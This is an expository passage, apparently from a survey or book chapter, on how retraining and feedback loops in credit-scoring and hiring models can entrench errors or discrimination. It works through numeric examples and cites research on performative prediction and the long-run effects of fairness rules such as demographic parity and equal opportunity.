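Suppose the test has three possible results. A trained person gets a clear pass 25% of the time and an unclear result 75% of the time. An untrained person gets an unclear result 40% of the time and a clear fail 60% of the time. The employer accepts people with a given result if it expects at least half of them to be qualified. The job is worth $10,000 to a worker. In each group, training costs less than $2,500 for 20% of people and less than $6,000 for 70%.

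| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share the employer believes to be qualified | 70% | 20% |
| Implied share qualified among unclear results | 81% | 32% |
| Does the employer accept unclear results? | yes | no |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 25% |
| Chance of the job without training | 40% | 0% |
| Value of training | $6,000 | $2,500 |
| Share who train | 70% | 20% |

The last row matches the first for both groups, so neither the employer nor the workers have a reason to change. In symbols, a belief π confirms itself if

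π = G(w × [h₁(π) − h₀(π)])

where w is the value of the job, h₁ and h₀ are the chances of getting it with and without training, and G(k) is the share of people whose training costs at most k. When the equation has more than one solution, groups that are alike in every other way can settle at different ones. Which of them a group reaches may depend only on what employers first believed.

Unlike the lender who rejected everyone with a short credit file, the employer is right. A few loans would have shown the lender its mistake, but if the employer tried out a few people from group B with unclear results, only 32% would be qualified, as it had predicted. To raise that share, the employer would have to accept unclear results for long enough, and publicly enough, that people in group B started to train.

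The trap also requires an employer that can tell the groups apart. If the groups are the same size and everyone faces one standard, 45% of applicants are qualified, including about 61% of those with unclear results. The employer therefore accepts people with unclear results, training becomes worth $6,000 to group B as well, and the gap closes. But if group B is three times as large as group A, only 47% of people with unclear results are qualified. The employer then rejects all of them, and group A stops training too.

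The argument shows that such a gap can sustain itself, but not how often real gaps arise this way. It also makes the strong assumption that applicants know roughly what standard an employer applies to people like them. Applicants need the same knowledge when deciding whether to apply, but a mistaken belief about the standard does more damage when they are deciding whether to train, because training can take years.

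### Advice that stops working when people follow it

A lender or employer can make improvement more attractive by telling people what would get them accepted. US law already requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for a refusal, and EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of important automated decisions. Researchers use the term recourse for advice to a rejected applicant on what to change. König and colleagues compare three ways of producing it:

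- A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest set of features that the model would accept.
- Causal recourse gives the cheapest action likely to win acceptance, allowing for the way that a change in one feature alters others.
- Improvement-focused recourse gives the cheapest action likely to make the applicant truly qualified.

If many people follow the advice and reapply, their records enter the next training set. König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone with the features that the old model would have accepted, whatever share of the new data comes from people who took the advice. They prove that this holds if

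P(Y = 1 | X, R) = P(Y = 1 | X)

where R records what advice, if any, the person followed. Among people who now have the same features, those who got there by following advice must be just as likely to succeed as those who were there already.

Advice can fail to make applicants more qualified if it tells them to change a result of being qualified rather than a cause. For example, skilled programmers are active on GitHub because they are skilled, so a candidate who only adds activity gains no skill. Once enough candidates have done this, the retrained model gives the activity less weight and rejects them again.

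Advice to make a real improvement can also fail. In an example from the paper, half of the candidates have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. All of them are active on GitHub, so activity doesn't help identify the qualified ones. Of the candidates without a degree, 45% are qualified, and those 45% are active on GitHub while the rest are not. The employer invites anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it rejects only people with neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, and it advises them to get a degree.

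The degree helps, but only 18% of these people are qualified even with it, because the rejected group are the people least able to work independently. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 records in the next training set come from them. Of the other 800, 400 have a degree, and 220 of those are qualified. Adding the 200 newcomers, of whom about 36 are qualified, lowers the qualified share of degree holders from 55% to 43% (256 of 600). The retrained model now rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

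In this example, the model used GitHub activity, which results from skill, to decide who needed the advice. Having followed the advice therefore became a sign of low ability, which the applicants' new features concealed. König and colleagues prove that validity is guaranteed if neither the model nor the advice relies on features that result from being qualified. But removing such features can make a model much less accurate.

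They also give two situations in which a model can keep using these features, as long as the advice concerns only causes. In the first, the unrecorded influences on a person are drawn afresh before the next decision, like the weather or someone's mood. This seems unlikely for a trait such as independence. In the second, those influences combine with the recorded features in a simple way, for instance by adding to them, so that a person's old and new records reveal the same amount about them.

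Experiments on five artificial datasets and one real dataset of college admissions gave a similar result. The researchers retrained each model on data in which a third of the people had followed the advice. In the admissions data, the share of these people whom the model accepted fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. With improvement-focused recourse, the share stayed the same in every dataset. The researchers had set up the experiments to make gaming the model easier than improving, so the first two methods always recommended gaming. The retraining data also included outcomes for people originally rejected, which a real lender wouldn't have.

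Even valid advice helps only applicants who can follow it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) measures effort as the smallest weighted change in an applicant's features that would lead to approval. If one rejected applicant needs $200 more income and another needs $400 more, the second needs twice as much effort by this measure. In mortgage data, rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men, even when the model met standard fairness criteria for its approvals and errors.

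Adding a penalty for this gap during training cut it by more than half, with modest changes in predictive performance. A version that accounted for the effect of one feature on another cut it by over 90%, but worsened accuracy and expected loan losses more. These figures measure distance on the model's own scale. One applicant may find it much harder than another to raise their income by $200, and mortgage records alone wouldn't show the difference.

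## Does retraining correct the errors or entrench them?

Retraining corrects an error only if the new data contain evidence of it. As in the short-file example, a lender that overestimates how reliably a group will repay soon finds out, but one that rejects the whole group gets no repayment data that could reveal its mistake.

Frequent retraining can therefore do harm even if applicants never change. The lender in that example, which breaks even at 70% repayment, had about a one in eight chance of wrongly rejecting short-file applicants after a sample of ten. If it lends to ten of them every year and retrains only on that year's loans, it runs that risk each year, and the chance that it has stopped lending to the group is 47% after five years and 72% after ten. With 100 such loans a year, the chance is only about 6% after ten years. Keeping older loans in the training data also helps, because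 one bad year moves the estimate less.

### Groups that every later model rejects

Chien and colleagues say that a system censors applicants with features x if, from some round onwards, every model rejects them, so the lender observes no outcomes for anyone with those features. Censoring isn't always a mistake, since the group may really be bad risks.

They describe four ways in which it can start:

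- **An unrepresentative first sample.** The lender starts from whatever records it has, and these happen to include no one from the group who repaid.
- **Poor data about the group.** In one example, 70 of 100 people in a group would repay, but the records wrongly show 28 of those 70 as defaults. The model learns a repayment rate of 42% and, with a threshold of 50%, rejects them all.
- **A change in operations.** The lender raises its threshold, as in the hard-times example in the first section.
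- **A shift in features.** A lender might stop collecting information on home ownership but leave it in the model, so that owners start to look like riskier applicants.

The researchers simulated three of these causes over repeated rounds of lending and compared each system with one that had no censoring. They calculated AUC, which measures how well a model ranks good applicants above bad ones, on both the data the lender had collected and an unbiased sample of everyone.

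| Cause | AUC on the lender's data | Same, without censoring | True AUC | Same, without censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative first sample | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.660 | 0.756 |
| Raised threshold | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.638 | 0.756 |
| Shift in features | 0.787 | 0.756 | 0.614 | 0.756 |

In every row, the lender with the worse model measures the better score. Its new data contained no outcomes for the censored group, which made up 15% of applicants, so its mistakes about them didn't affect the score.

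In a longer set of experiments, 100 new applicants arrived in each of 12 rounds. When the starting data contained only bad outcomes for the group, the retrained models approved 0% of its members. With representative starting data, the same procedure approved 58.6% of the group and 33.8% of applicants overall, so the lender had shut out people who were better risks than average. In other versions of the simulation, a few members of the group got loans (at most 2.7%), but too few to correct the model within 12 rounds.

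A lender that checked its approval rates would notice if no one in a large group ever got a loan. But the group may be a combination that nobody thinks to check, such as people under 35 without a credit card.

### An employer that loses the ability to judge a group

An employer can also stop hiring from a group that it once judged well. Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, assume that an employer judges applicants more accurately if it has recently hired people like them. Old records go out of date, and employees who understood a group's qualifications leave. In their model:

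1. Applicants' skill follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the same for every group.
2. The employer sees skill plus random noise with variance σ². The noisier the signal, the closer to average it takes each applicant to be.
3. It hires anyone whose estimated skill is above τ, a bar set higher than the average applicant.
4. The more people it hires from the group, the less noise there is in the next round.

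With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and P for the size of the group, the share hired and the next round's noise are

q = 1 − Φ(τ√(1 + σ²))

next σ² = 1 / (P × q)ᵇ

where b sets how quickly hiring reduces the noise. The table follows two groups that differ only in how well the employer can judge them at the start. It uses values from an example in the paper: P = 12 (in the model's own units), τ = 1 and b = 1.

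| Round | Group A: noise | Group A: hired | Group B: noise | Group B: hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 5.7% | 2.50 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 1.46 | 5.8% | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 5.9% | 3.09 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1.40 | 6.1% | 3.87 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 1.37 | 6.2% | 6.09 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 1.35 | 6.3% | 21.5 | 0.0% |
| Long run | 1.24 | 6.7% | unlimited | 0% |

With these values, a group recovers if its noise starts below about 1.99 and disappears from the workforce if its noise starts higher. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that these are the only two long-run outcomes, and that every group disappears if the bar is high enough. Applicants in this model make no choices, unlike those in Coate and Loury's account of groups that stop training.

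Because the outcome depends on the starting level, a short, large intervention can do more than a long, mild one. If the employer hired 5% of group B in a single round, the noise would fall to 1.67 and the group would recover without further help. If it hired 4% every round for ten years, the noise would stay at 2.08, and the decline would resume as soon as the policy ended. Matching group A's long-run rate of 6.7% for one round would also be enough. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that equalising rates in this way always works if the disadvantaged group has a lasting positive hiring rate to reach.

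A small group may have no starting level of noise that would save it. This happens with P = 11 instead of 12, because even at its best the group supplies too few hires to keep the employer's judgement accurate. When two groups compete for a small enough fixed number of jobs, the smaller group ends up with none, even if both start with equal hiring rates.

The researchers also simulated an employer that fits a regression to its latest hires and uses it to judge 5,000 new applicants per round. With perfect knowledge, it would have hired 30% of them. After 100 rounds, it was hiring either nobody or between 20.0% and 25.1%, and a larger initial dataset made the better outcome more likely. The employer sometimes ended up hiring nobody partly because of regularisation, a common technique that pulls a model's estimates towards zero when data are scarce. Here it made every applicant look average,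 which wasn't good enough to be hired.

The result depends on a high bar, which limits how far it applies to lending. If τ is below the average, the same formula gives a higher acceptance rate as the signal gets noisier. With poor information, a lender willing to accept the average applicant would accept almost everyone and then learn from their repayments. The trap also disappears if knowledge gained from other groups keeps the noise below the critical level.

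### Better scores from worse data

A lender that tests its models on its own records may see the scores improve as those records become less representative. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) simulated a bank using data on credit card customers in Taiwan and borrowers from two online lenders, one Chinese and one American. The bank began with a random sample of people whose outcomes it knew. In each later round, it accepted the new applicants its model predicted would repay and added only their outcomes to its data. The researchers compared this bank with an "oracle" that had every applicant's outcome.

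The bank's recall, here the share of known repayers its model would accept, rose well above the oracle's. Precision, the share of accepted people who repaid, held steady or improved slightly. Accuracy usually fell a little, but Scarone and Baeza-Yates point out that an observer could easily blame the drop on the economy and conclude the system was improving.

This can happen even if the model never changes. In an invented example, the first sample has 800 people who repay and 200 who default. The model accepts 720 of the repayers and 100 of the defaulters. An identical group applies in each of ten more rounds, but the bank records outcomes only for the people it accepts.

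| | First sample | Bank's records after ten more rounds | All applicants over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who repay | 800 | 8,000 | 8,800 |
| People who default | 200 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 87% | 82% |
| Share of repayers the model accepts | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Share of defaulters the model rejects | 50% | 8% | 50% |

Rejected applicants never enter the records, so the model seems to accept nearly every good applicant and reject hardly any defaulters. Measured accuracy drifts towards the repayment rate among accepted applicants. That rate is 88% here, so measured accuracy rises, but it would fall if the rate were below 82%.

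The table may explain why two descriptions of the researchers' next study, *The Illusion of Improvement* (2026), conflict. The study tested five kinds of reject inference over ten rounds of retraining. Bücker cites it as finding that such methods can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Yet Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, reports that the worst strategy had the highest accuracy and the highest recall in all six combinations of dataset and model. Both descriptions can be true if one refers to recall for defaulters and the other to recall for repayers.

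Simple extrapolation, the strategy that scored so well, labels rejected applicants with the model's own predictions. Since the model rejected them for being likely to default, they all enter the training data as defaulters. In the example above, the default rate in the training data would be 28% instead of the true 20%, while training on accepted people alone would give 12%. Scarone reports the same pattern on the Taiwanese data. By the tenth round, defaulters made up 26.8% of the training data with simple extrapolation and 17.1% with accepted people only, compared with 22.0% of the population. The labels agree with the model that produced them, which makes the next model look accurate. The oracle, which had the true outcomes, scored lower on accuracy than the bank that ignored rejected applicants.

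Scarone proposes tracking the default rate in the training data as a warning sign. This check would catch simple extrapolation. Two other methods of reject inference kept the rate about as close to the population's as the oracle did, but a method could produce the right number of defaulters and still label the wrong people as defaulters. A real lender also doesn't know the default rate of its whole applicant pool unless it accepts some applicants whom its model would reject.

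### When applicants adapt to a model that writes its own labels

Training on a model's own labels can also make the next model accept too many applicants. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies a decision-maker that retrains on a few examples labelled by people and many labelled by its latest model. Each year's applicants see the previous model and change their features to pass it. These changes are real improvements, not gaming.

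In a small example from the paper, the training set has four people, two of them qualified. Four applicants improve themselves, and three become qualified, but the model labels all four as qualified. People then label two more examples, one of them qualified. Seven of the ten people in the training set are now labeled qualified, up from half, so the next model accepts a larger share of applicants.

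Xie and Zhang prove that, in their setting, the acceptance rate rises with every round of retraining. If human labels are scarce enough, the model eventually accepts everyone. In their experiments, one human label for every 20 from the model was often too few to prevent this. The share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall at the same time, because a lenient model gives people less reason to improve.

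Simple extrapolation had the opposite effect because it labelled only rejected applicants, while the lender used real outcomes for the rest. Xie and Zhang's model labels everyone, including people who have just changed themselves to pass it. A lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repay, which limits the drift. An employer may be more exposed to drift if it trains on recruiters' shortlists and the recruiters mostly follow the model's recommendations, because most of the recruiters' labels then repeat the model's.

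### Where repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt founded the theory of performative prediction in 2020 to study models that change the people they predict. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a person with record z. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ)

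A stable model is one that this step leaves unchanged, because it already fits the population it produces better than any alternative does.

A lender's higher interest rates for risky-looking borrowers can cause some of the defaults it predicts, as in the first section. Suppose the actual default rate is 0.10 plus half the predicted rate. The lender's first estimate, from before it priced loans by risk, is 0.10. Pricing loans with that estimate raises the default rate to 0.15, so the retrained model predicts 0.15. Further retraining gives 0.175, then 0.1875, and the estimates approach 0.20. If the first estimate were 0.60 instead, the next ones would be 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, and they would also approach 0.20.

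Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles in this way if

εβ / γ < 1

Here ε is the sensitivity of the population, or how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how strongly a change in the data affects the fitted model, and the strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit. The condition means that people must respond weakly enough for each round of retraining to cause a smaller change than the last. In the example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable model halves every round.

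*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, adds that the guarantee holds even if no available model describes the population perfectly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that it fails if the loss lacks either assumed property or if people respond too strongly to the predictions. For example, if the default rate were 0.10 plus 1.2 times the predicted rate, each retraining would raise the estimate, from 0.10 to 0.22, 0.36, 0.54, 0.74 and 0.99, until the model predicted that everyone would default and everyone did.

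A stable model can be a bad one. At the stable estimate of 0.20, the lender predicts 20% defaults and gets 20%, so it sees no reason in its records to change the model. Yet half of those defaults happen only because of the prediction. The model's average squared error is 0.16. Predicting no defaults would reduce the error to 0.10, because only 10% of borrowers would then default. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest error of any model. When people respond only weakly to predictions, the stable model is close to the most accurate one.

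Even the most accurate model may be bad for borrowers. In the runaway case, the final model has zero error because it predicts that everyone will default, and that prediction causes them to default. The theory ranks models by how well they predict, so a lender that cares about its profits or its customers has to assess the effects on them separately.

### Why thresholds break the guarantee

The convergence condition requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the population. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that this condition fails whenever a decision depends on a threshold, since a tiny change in a score can turn a rejection into a loan.

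Suppose a lender offers budgeting help to borrowers whose predicted default rate is at least 15%, and the help lowers their actual default rate from 20% to 10%. If a model predicts 20%, the lender offers help, so the next model learns a rate of 10%. The lender then stops offering help, and the model after that learns 20% again. The estimates alternate forever, and no stable model exists.

If the lender instead charged these borrowers a higher rate when their predicted default risk was above the threshold, and 20% then defaulted compared with 10% below it, predictions of 10% and 20% would both be stable. Which one the lender reached would depend on its initial prediction, much as in Baek and Makhdoumi's hiring model.

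Farina and Perdomo show that a lender can always achieve a weaker kind of stability by choosing at random among several models. In the budgeting example, it could pick randomly between predictions just above and just below 15%. Half the borrowers would then get help, about 15% of all borrowers would default, and no single model would predict those pooled outcomes much better.

Their method finds such a mixture after deploying roughly d × log(1/e) models, where d is the number of parameters and e is the error the lender will tolerate. They also prove that, for small errors, no method can do much better in the worst case. Ignoring constants, a scorecard with 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01 would need about 90 deployments. A website can manage that in a few years, but a lender that waits two years for each round of outcomes can't. Lenders may therefore spend most of their time before reaching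 a stable state, so the size and direction of early errors would matter more than where the process ends.

### Stable on the accepted sample, wrong about everyone else

These results assume that the decision-maker sees every applicant's outcome. If it sees outcomes only for accepted applicants, retraining can settle on a model that fits those applicants well but is wrong about the rejected ones.

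Valdrighi and colleagues prove how bad this can get, using an example with two kinds of applicant. Nine in ten applicants have the feature x = −1, the rest have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model gives each applicant the score θx, where θ lies between 0 and a maximum B, and accepts anyone who scores at least 0.

- If the lender saw every outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0. Everyone would score 0, and everyone would get a loan.
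- If θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender accepts only people with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining moves θ up to B, which fits them best.

With B = 5, the lender ends up predicting a 0.7% chance of repayment for applicants with x = −1, who make up 90% of the pool and would all repay. The population never responded to the model, so ε is 0, and under the ordinary theorem retraining would converge immediately to the right answer. The example is extreme by design, since the model can raise its predicted chance of repayment for one kind of applicant only by lowering it for the other. Real scorecards are more flexible, but they still have no outcomes for the people they reject.

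Valdrighi and colleagues propose a correction that uses rejected applicants' features and a range for their chance of repaying, from l to u. Accepted applicants contribute their real outcomes to the loss. Each rejected applicant contributes a worst-case loss:

ℓ(x, 0; θ) + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)), where Δ = ℓ(x, 1; θ) − ℓ(x, 0; θ)

This expression is never lower than the expected loss for any repayment chance in the range, so a model can't score well by making confident but wrong predictions about people the lender has never lent to.

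The lender estimates a range for rejected applicants' repayment rates by comparing them with similar accepted applicants. Suppose people with a score of 60 repay 80% of the time, and the lender assumes that the repayment rate changes by at most 2 percentage points for each point of score. Someone with a score of 50 then has between a 60% and a 100% chance of repaying. At a score of 30, the range runs from 20% to 100%, which is too wide to be much use. Each time a model accepts a new kind of applicant, the lender can narrow the ranges for similar people.

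The researchers prove that the corrected models eventually stay within κ / (1 − η) of the stable model that a lender who saw every applicant's outcome would reach. Here κ is the largest error that the correction can introduce in one round, and η is εβ/γ. This limit is 2κ when η is 0.5 and 10κ when η is 0.9. The researchers don't prove that the corrected models ever stop changing.

A simulation based on FICO scores tested the method with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. After each round, credit scores rose for people more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction. The lender also tried to keep average scores similar for Black and white applicants. The average range for rejected applicants soon narrowed from the full range of 0–1 to a width of about 0.1, and ended at roughly 0.16 to 0.24. The corrected models came closer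 than any of the alternatives to the stable model based on all outcomes. Reusing data from earlier rounds without the correction made almost no difference. A standard statistical adjustment for missing outcomes failed completely, probably because it works only if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance.

The simulation avoided the problem with thresholds by having people respond smoothly to their predicted chance of repaying instead of to the yes-or-no decision. In the main experiments, the lender also knew the true limit on how fast repayment changes between similar applicants. The average loss changed little when the assumed limit was 50% too high or too low. But if the limit is too low, the true repayment chance may lie outside the range, and the guarantee no longer holds.

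A lender with a fixed threshold can't estimate that limit from accepted applicants alone, because repayment could change abruptly just below the threshold, where the lender has no data. In another experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the limit from a small number of applicants the lender had accepted at random.

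## Do fairness rules help the groups they protect in the long run?

Retraining can lead a lender to reject everyone in a group, even though most of them would repay. A fairness rule might fix this by requiring every new model to treat groups equally by some measure. But a rule that gets a group more loans today also changes its members' credit records, which the next model will use to evaluate them.

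### Two fairness rules

Demographic parity requires a lender to accept the same share of applicants from each group:

P(accepted | group A) = P(accepted | group B)

Equal opportunity requires it to accept the same share of the applicants who would repay:

P(accepted | would repay, group A) = P(accepted | would repay, group B)

Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 60 in group A and 80 in group B would repay. A lender that accepts 50 people from each group satisfies demographic parity. Suppose a second lender can identify perfectly who would repay, and accepts 45 of the 60 in group A and 60 of the 80 in group B. It satisfies equal opportunity, because it accepts 75% of those who would repay in each group. But it violates demographic parity, because it accepts 45% of all applicants from group A and 60% from group B.

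Both rules let the lender decide how many people to accept overall, so it will choose the most profitable number that keeps the groups equal. It usually has to set a different threshold for each group, which may expose it to legal challenges.

### How more loans can lower a group's credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to a group's credit scores after one round of lending:

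1. The lender sets a threshold for each group and lends to everyone at or above it.
2. A borrower who repays gains points, and one who defaults loses points.
3. People whom the lender rejects keep the scores they had.

The average change in group j's scores is

Δμ_j = Σ π_j(x) τ_j(x) Δ(x), summed over all scores x

where π_j(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ_j(x) is the chance that the lender accepts them, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score for a borrower who starts at x. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. If people with score x repay with probability ρ(x), then

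Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x))

A loan raises a borrower's credit score on average when the chance of repayment is above 150/225, or 67%. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. People with a repayment chance between 67% and 80% would on average gain from loans that a profit-seeking lender won't make. A fairness rule can help them, but it can also lead the lender to approve people below 67%, whose scores would fall on average.

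In an invented example, group A has 500 people in five equal bands, from the highest scores to the lowest.

| Lender accepts | Repayment rate in the last band added | Expected change per loan in that band | Average change across group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| Top 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| Top 60% | 60% | −15 | +9.0 |
| Top 80% | 40% | −60 | −3.0 |
| Everyone | 20% | −105 | −24.0 |

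Liu and colleagues distinguish improvement, stagnation and decline in a group's average score. In this example, the score improves when the lender accepts less than 75% of the group, stagnates at 75% and declines above that. Liu and colleagues also compare each outcome with the result of lending for profit alone, which here means accepting the top 20%. At a 60% acceptance rate, the group's score improves, but by less than it would with no fairness rule.

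The example also has a group B of 4,500 people, again in five equal bands, with repayment rates of 98%, 95%, 92%, 88% and 60%. The lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default.

| Lender's rule | Group B accepted | Group A accepted | Average change in group A's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 80% | 20% | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 80% | 71% | +2.6 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −3.0 |

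Demographic parity does harm here because group A is small. Raising both groups' acceptance rates from 60% to 80% loses the lender $20,000 on 100 loans to group A but earns it $36,000 on 900 loans to group B, so the lender accepts the losses on group A to make more loans to group B. If the groups were the same size, the lender would profit most under either rule by accepting 40% of group A, and group A's average score would rise by 12 points, more than with no rule.

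### Results on American credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, covering a group of white people and a smaller group of Black people. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit-seeking changed it by about the same amount, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither fairness rule lowered the group's average. The lender then needs a 91% repayment rate to break even, so it turns away many more people who would gain from a loan.

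Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the group it is meant to protect. Suppose that in group A, 30% of people have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance, while in group B, 60% have a 90% chance and the rest have a 75% chance. A lender that requires at least an 80% chance accepts 30% of group A and 60% of group B. It therefore accepts 80% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 64% of those in group B, where many who would repay are in the rejected 75% category. Equal opportunity requires these two shares to be equal. If group A is the smaller group, the lender loses the least money by cutting group A's acceptance rate from 30% to 24%.

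Liu and colleagues prove that a fairness rule has more room to help a group before it does harm if the lender underestimates the group's scores, because such a lender accepts too few of its members. Lenders that learn only from the people they accept can easily make this mistake. In the earlier example, applicants with short credit files had a true repayment rate of 80%, so a rule that forced the lender to accept them would have raised their scores by 30 points on average.

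Liu and colleagues also prove that a lender that only maximizes profit can't lower a group's average score. To prove this, they assume that any loan profitable to the lender raises the borrower's expected score, which may not hold if the lender charges very high interest.

### What loans do to real credit records

Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017) show in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* that a loan can lower a borrower's credit score even without a default. They followed 51,355 first-time applicants to a British chain of loan shops, whose average loan was £288 at an annualised interest rate above 700%. The company assigned applicants to loan officers at random, and some officers approved more loans than others, so comparing the applicants of lenient and strict officers isolates the effect of the loan.

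Taking a loan cut the average borrower's credit score by 4.7% within the same quarter, or about 25 points at the sample's average score. Late payment can't explain the drop, because borrowers' repayment records stayed the same or improved that quarter. The researchers concluded that other lenders treat the use of high-cost credit as a sign of financial trouble. Among applicants whose scores were already low, near the company's minimum, taking a loan made no difference to later scores.

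The 2017 draft reported that the average borrower later defaulted more. The published version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (2021), reports no effect on later repayment, although the loans lowered credit scores and reduced later credit from banks.

That finding conflicts with the assumption in Liu and colleagues' model that a person's score determines their chance of repaying. In the British data, the loan lowered borrowers' scores but left repayment unchanged. Banks then lent less to people who were as reliable as before. Some of the decline in a model like Liu and colleagues' may therefore be a decline in reputation only, though it still reduces the borrower's access to credit.

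If every loan in Liu and colleagues' example also carried a 25-point penalty, repayment would add a net 50 points to the borrower's score, default would take away 175, and borrowers would need a 78% chance of repayment for their scores to rise on average. A lender that needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even would then reject hardly any applicants who could expect to gain. This is only an illustration, because the two studies use different scoring scales and a cheap bank loan may not carry such a penalty.

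Loans designed to improve credit scores don't reliably do so either. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, by Jamison, Karlan and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of one such product, a credit-builder loan. The loan had no effect on scores on average, and it made people fall behind on loans they already had. People who chose to take it improved more than people who didn't, but the trial implies that they would have improved anyway. A lender that looked only at its own borrowers' rising scores would conclude that its loans were helping.

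Credit scores also leave out much of what a loan does for a borrower. In *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt used data on 99% of the payday loans approved in the UK over two years and found that the loans briefly eased borrowers' cash shortages. A loan that covers an urgent bill may be worth taking even if it lowers the borrower's score.

### Managers who lower the performance they record

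Hiring more people from a group may not improve the group's performance record if the workplace treats them badly. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied cashiers at a French grocery chain whose schedules put them under different managers almost at random. When minority cashiers worked under managers who showed more bias on an implicit association test, they were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers showed no such effect. Biased managers seem to have interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort.

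Replacing managers' opinions with objective measures wouldn't solve this problem. Rambachan and Roth found that a model trained on performance can favour a group an employer held to a higher standard, but their result requires fair performance data. The French scanning speeds could be accurate and still reflect the manager's bias. A hiring model trained on them would underrate minority applicants, and a rule that equalised hiring rates would not correct the records.

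### When the rule applies year after year

Liu and colleagues looked one round ahead. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, asked where groups end up if a lender applies the same fairness rule indefinitely. They track the share of a group that is qualified, α, which changes each round as follows:

next α = g₀(1 − α) + g₁α

Here g₀ is the share of unqualified people who become qualified, and g₁ is the share of qualified people who stay qualified. Both depend on how many people the lender accepts. Acceptance may help people by giving them resources or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the leg-up effect. It may also weaken their motivation, since they already have what they wanted.

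In the table's invented example, a fairness rule raises a group's acceptance rates, which then stay fixed for simplicity. In the leg-up case, 30% of unqualified people become qualified after an acceptance, compared with 10% after a rejection, and 90% of qualified people stay qualified after an acceptance, compared with 70% after a rejection. The other case swaps the figures for acceptance and rejection.

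| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 50% | 80% |
| Unqualified people accepted | 10% | 30% |
| Long-run share qualified if acceptance helps | 38% | 53% |
| Long-run share qualified if acceptance weakens motivation | 58% | 48% |

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for gaps between groups. They assume that equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, but that the groups respond differently to decisions. If acceptance helps, both fairness rules narrow the long-run gap or leave it unchanged. If acceptance weakens motivation, neither rule narrows the gap and both can widen it.

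Either rule makes two groups unequal if they would have become equally qualified without any rule but equally qualified members of each have different scores. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, also found that demographic parity can break equality between groups. In other cases it restored equality, but the groups sometimes settled at a worse level of qualification.

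Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on the same kind of credit score data as Liu and colleagues, but their results favoured demographic parity more. Demographic parity generally brought Black and white repayment rates closer together than equal opportunity did, and in some settings equal opportunity widened the gap. The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about lending to people who are likely to default. Such a loan lowers the borrower's expected score in Liu and colleagues' model, while in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, being accepted never makes anyone less likely to qualify later.

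Neither assumption fits all loans. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment, while the British and American studies found that some loans lowered scores or led to missed payments. The loan's terms and the support offered with it probably matter more than the lender's fairness rule. Zhang and colleagues also prove that raising any of the four chances of being qualified in the next round, for accepted or rejected people, raises the long-run share who are qualified, so helping rejected applicants prepare is useful whichever effect dominates.

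### When lending to more people pays off later

A fairer policy may cost a lender less than it appears to, because some of the extra borrowers become better customers. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, studied lenders that choose a policy by minimising

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

where λ is the weight on fairness, between 0 and 1. They calculate each policy from current data, then measure its results on the population that its own decisions produce.

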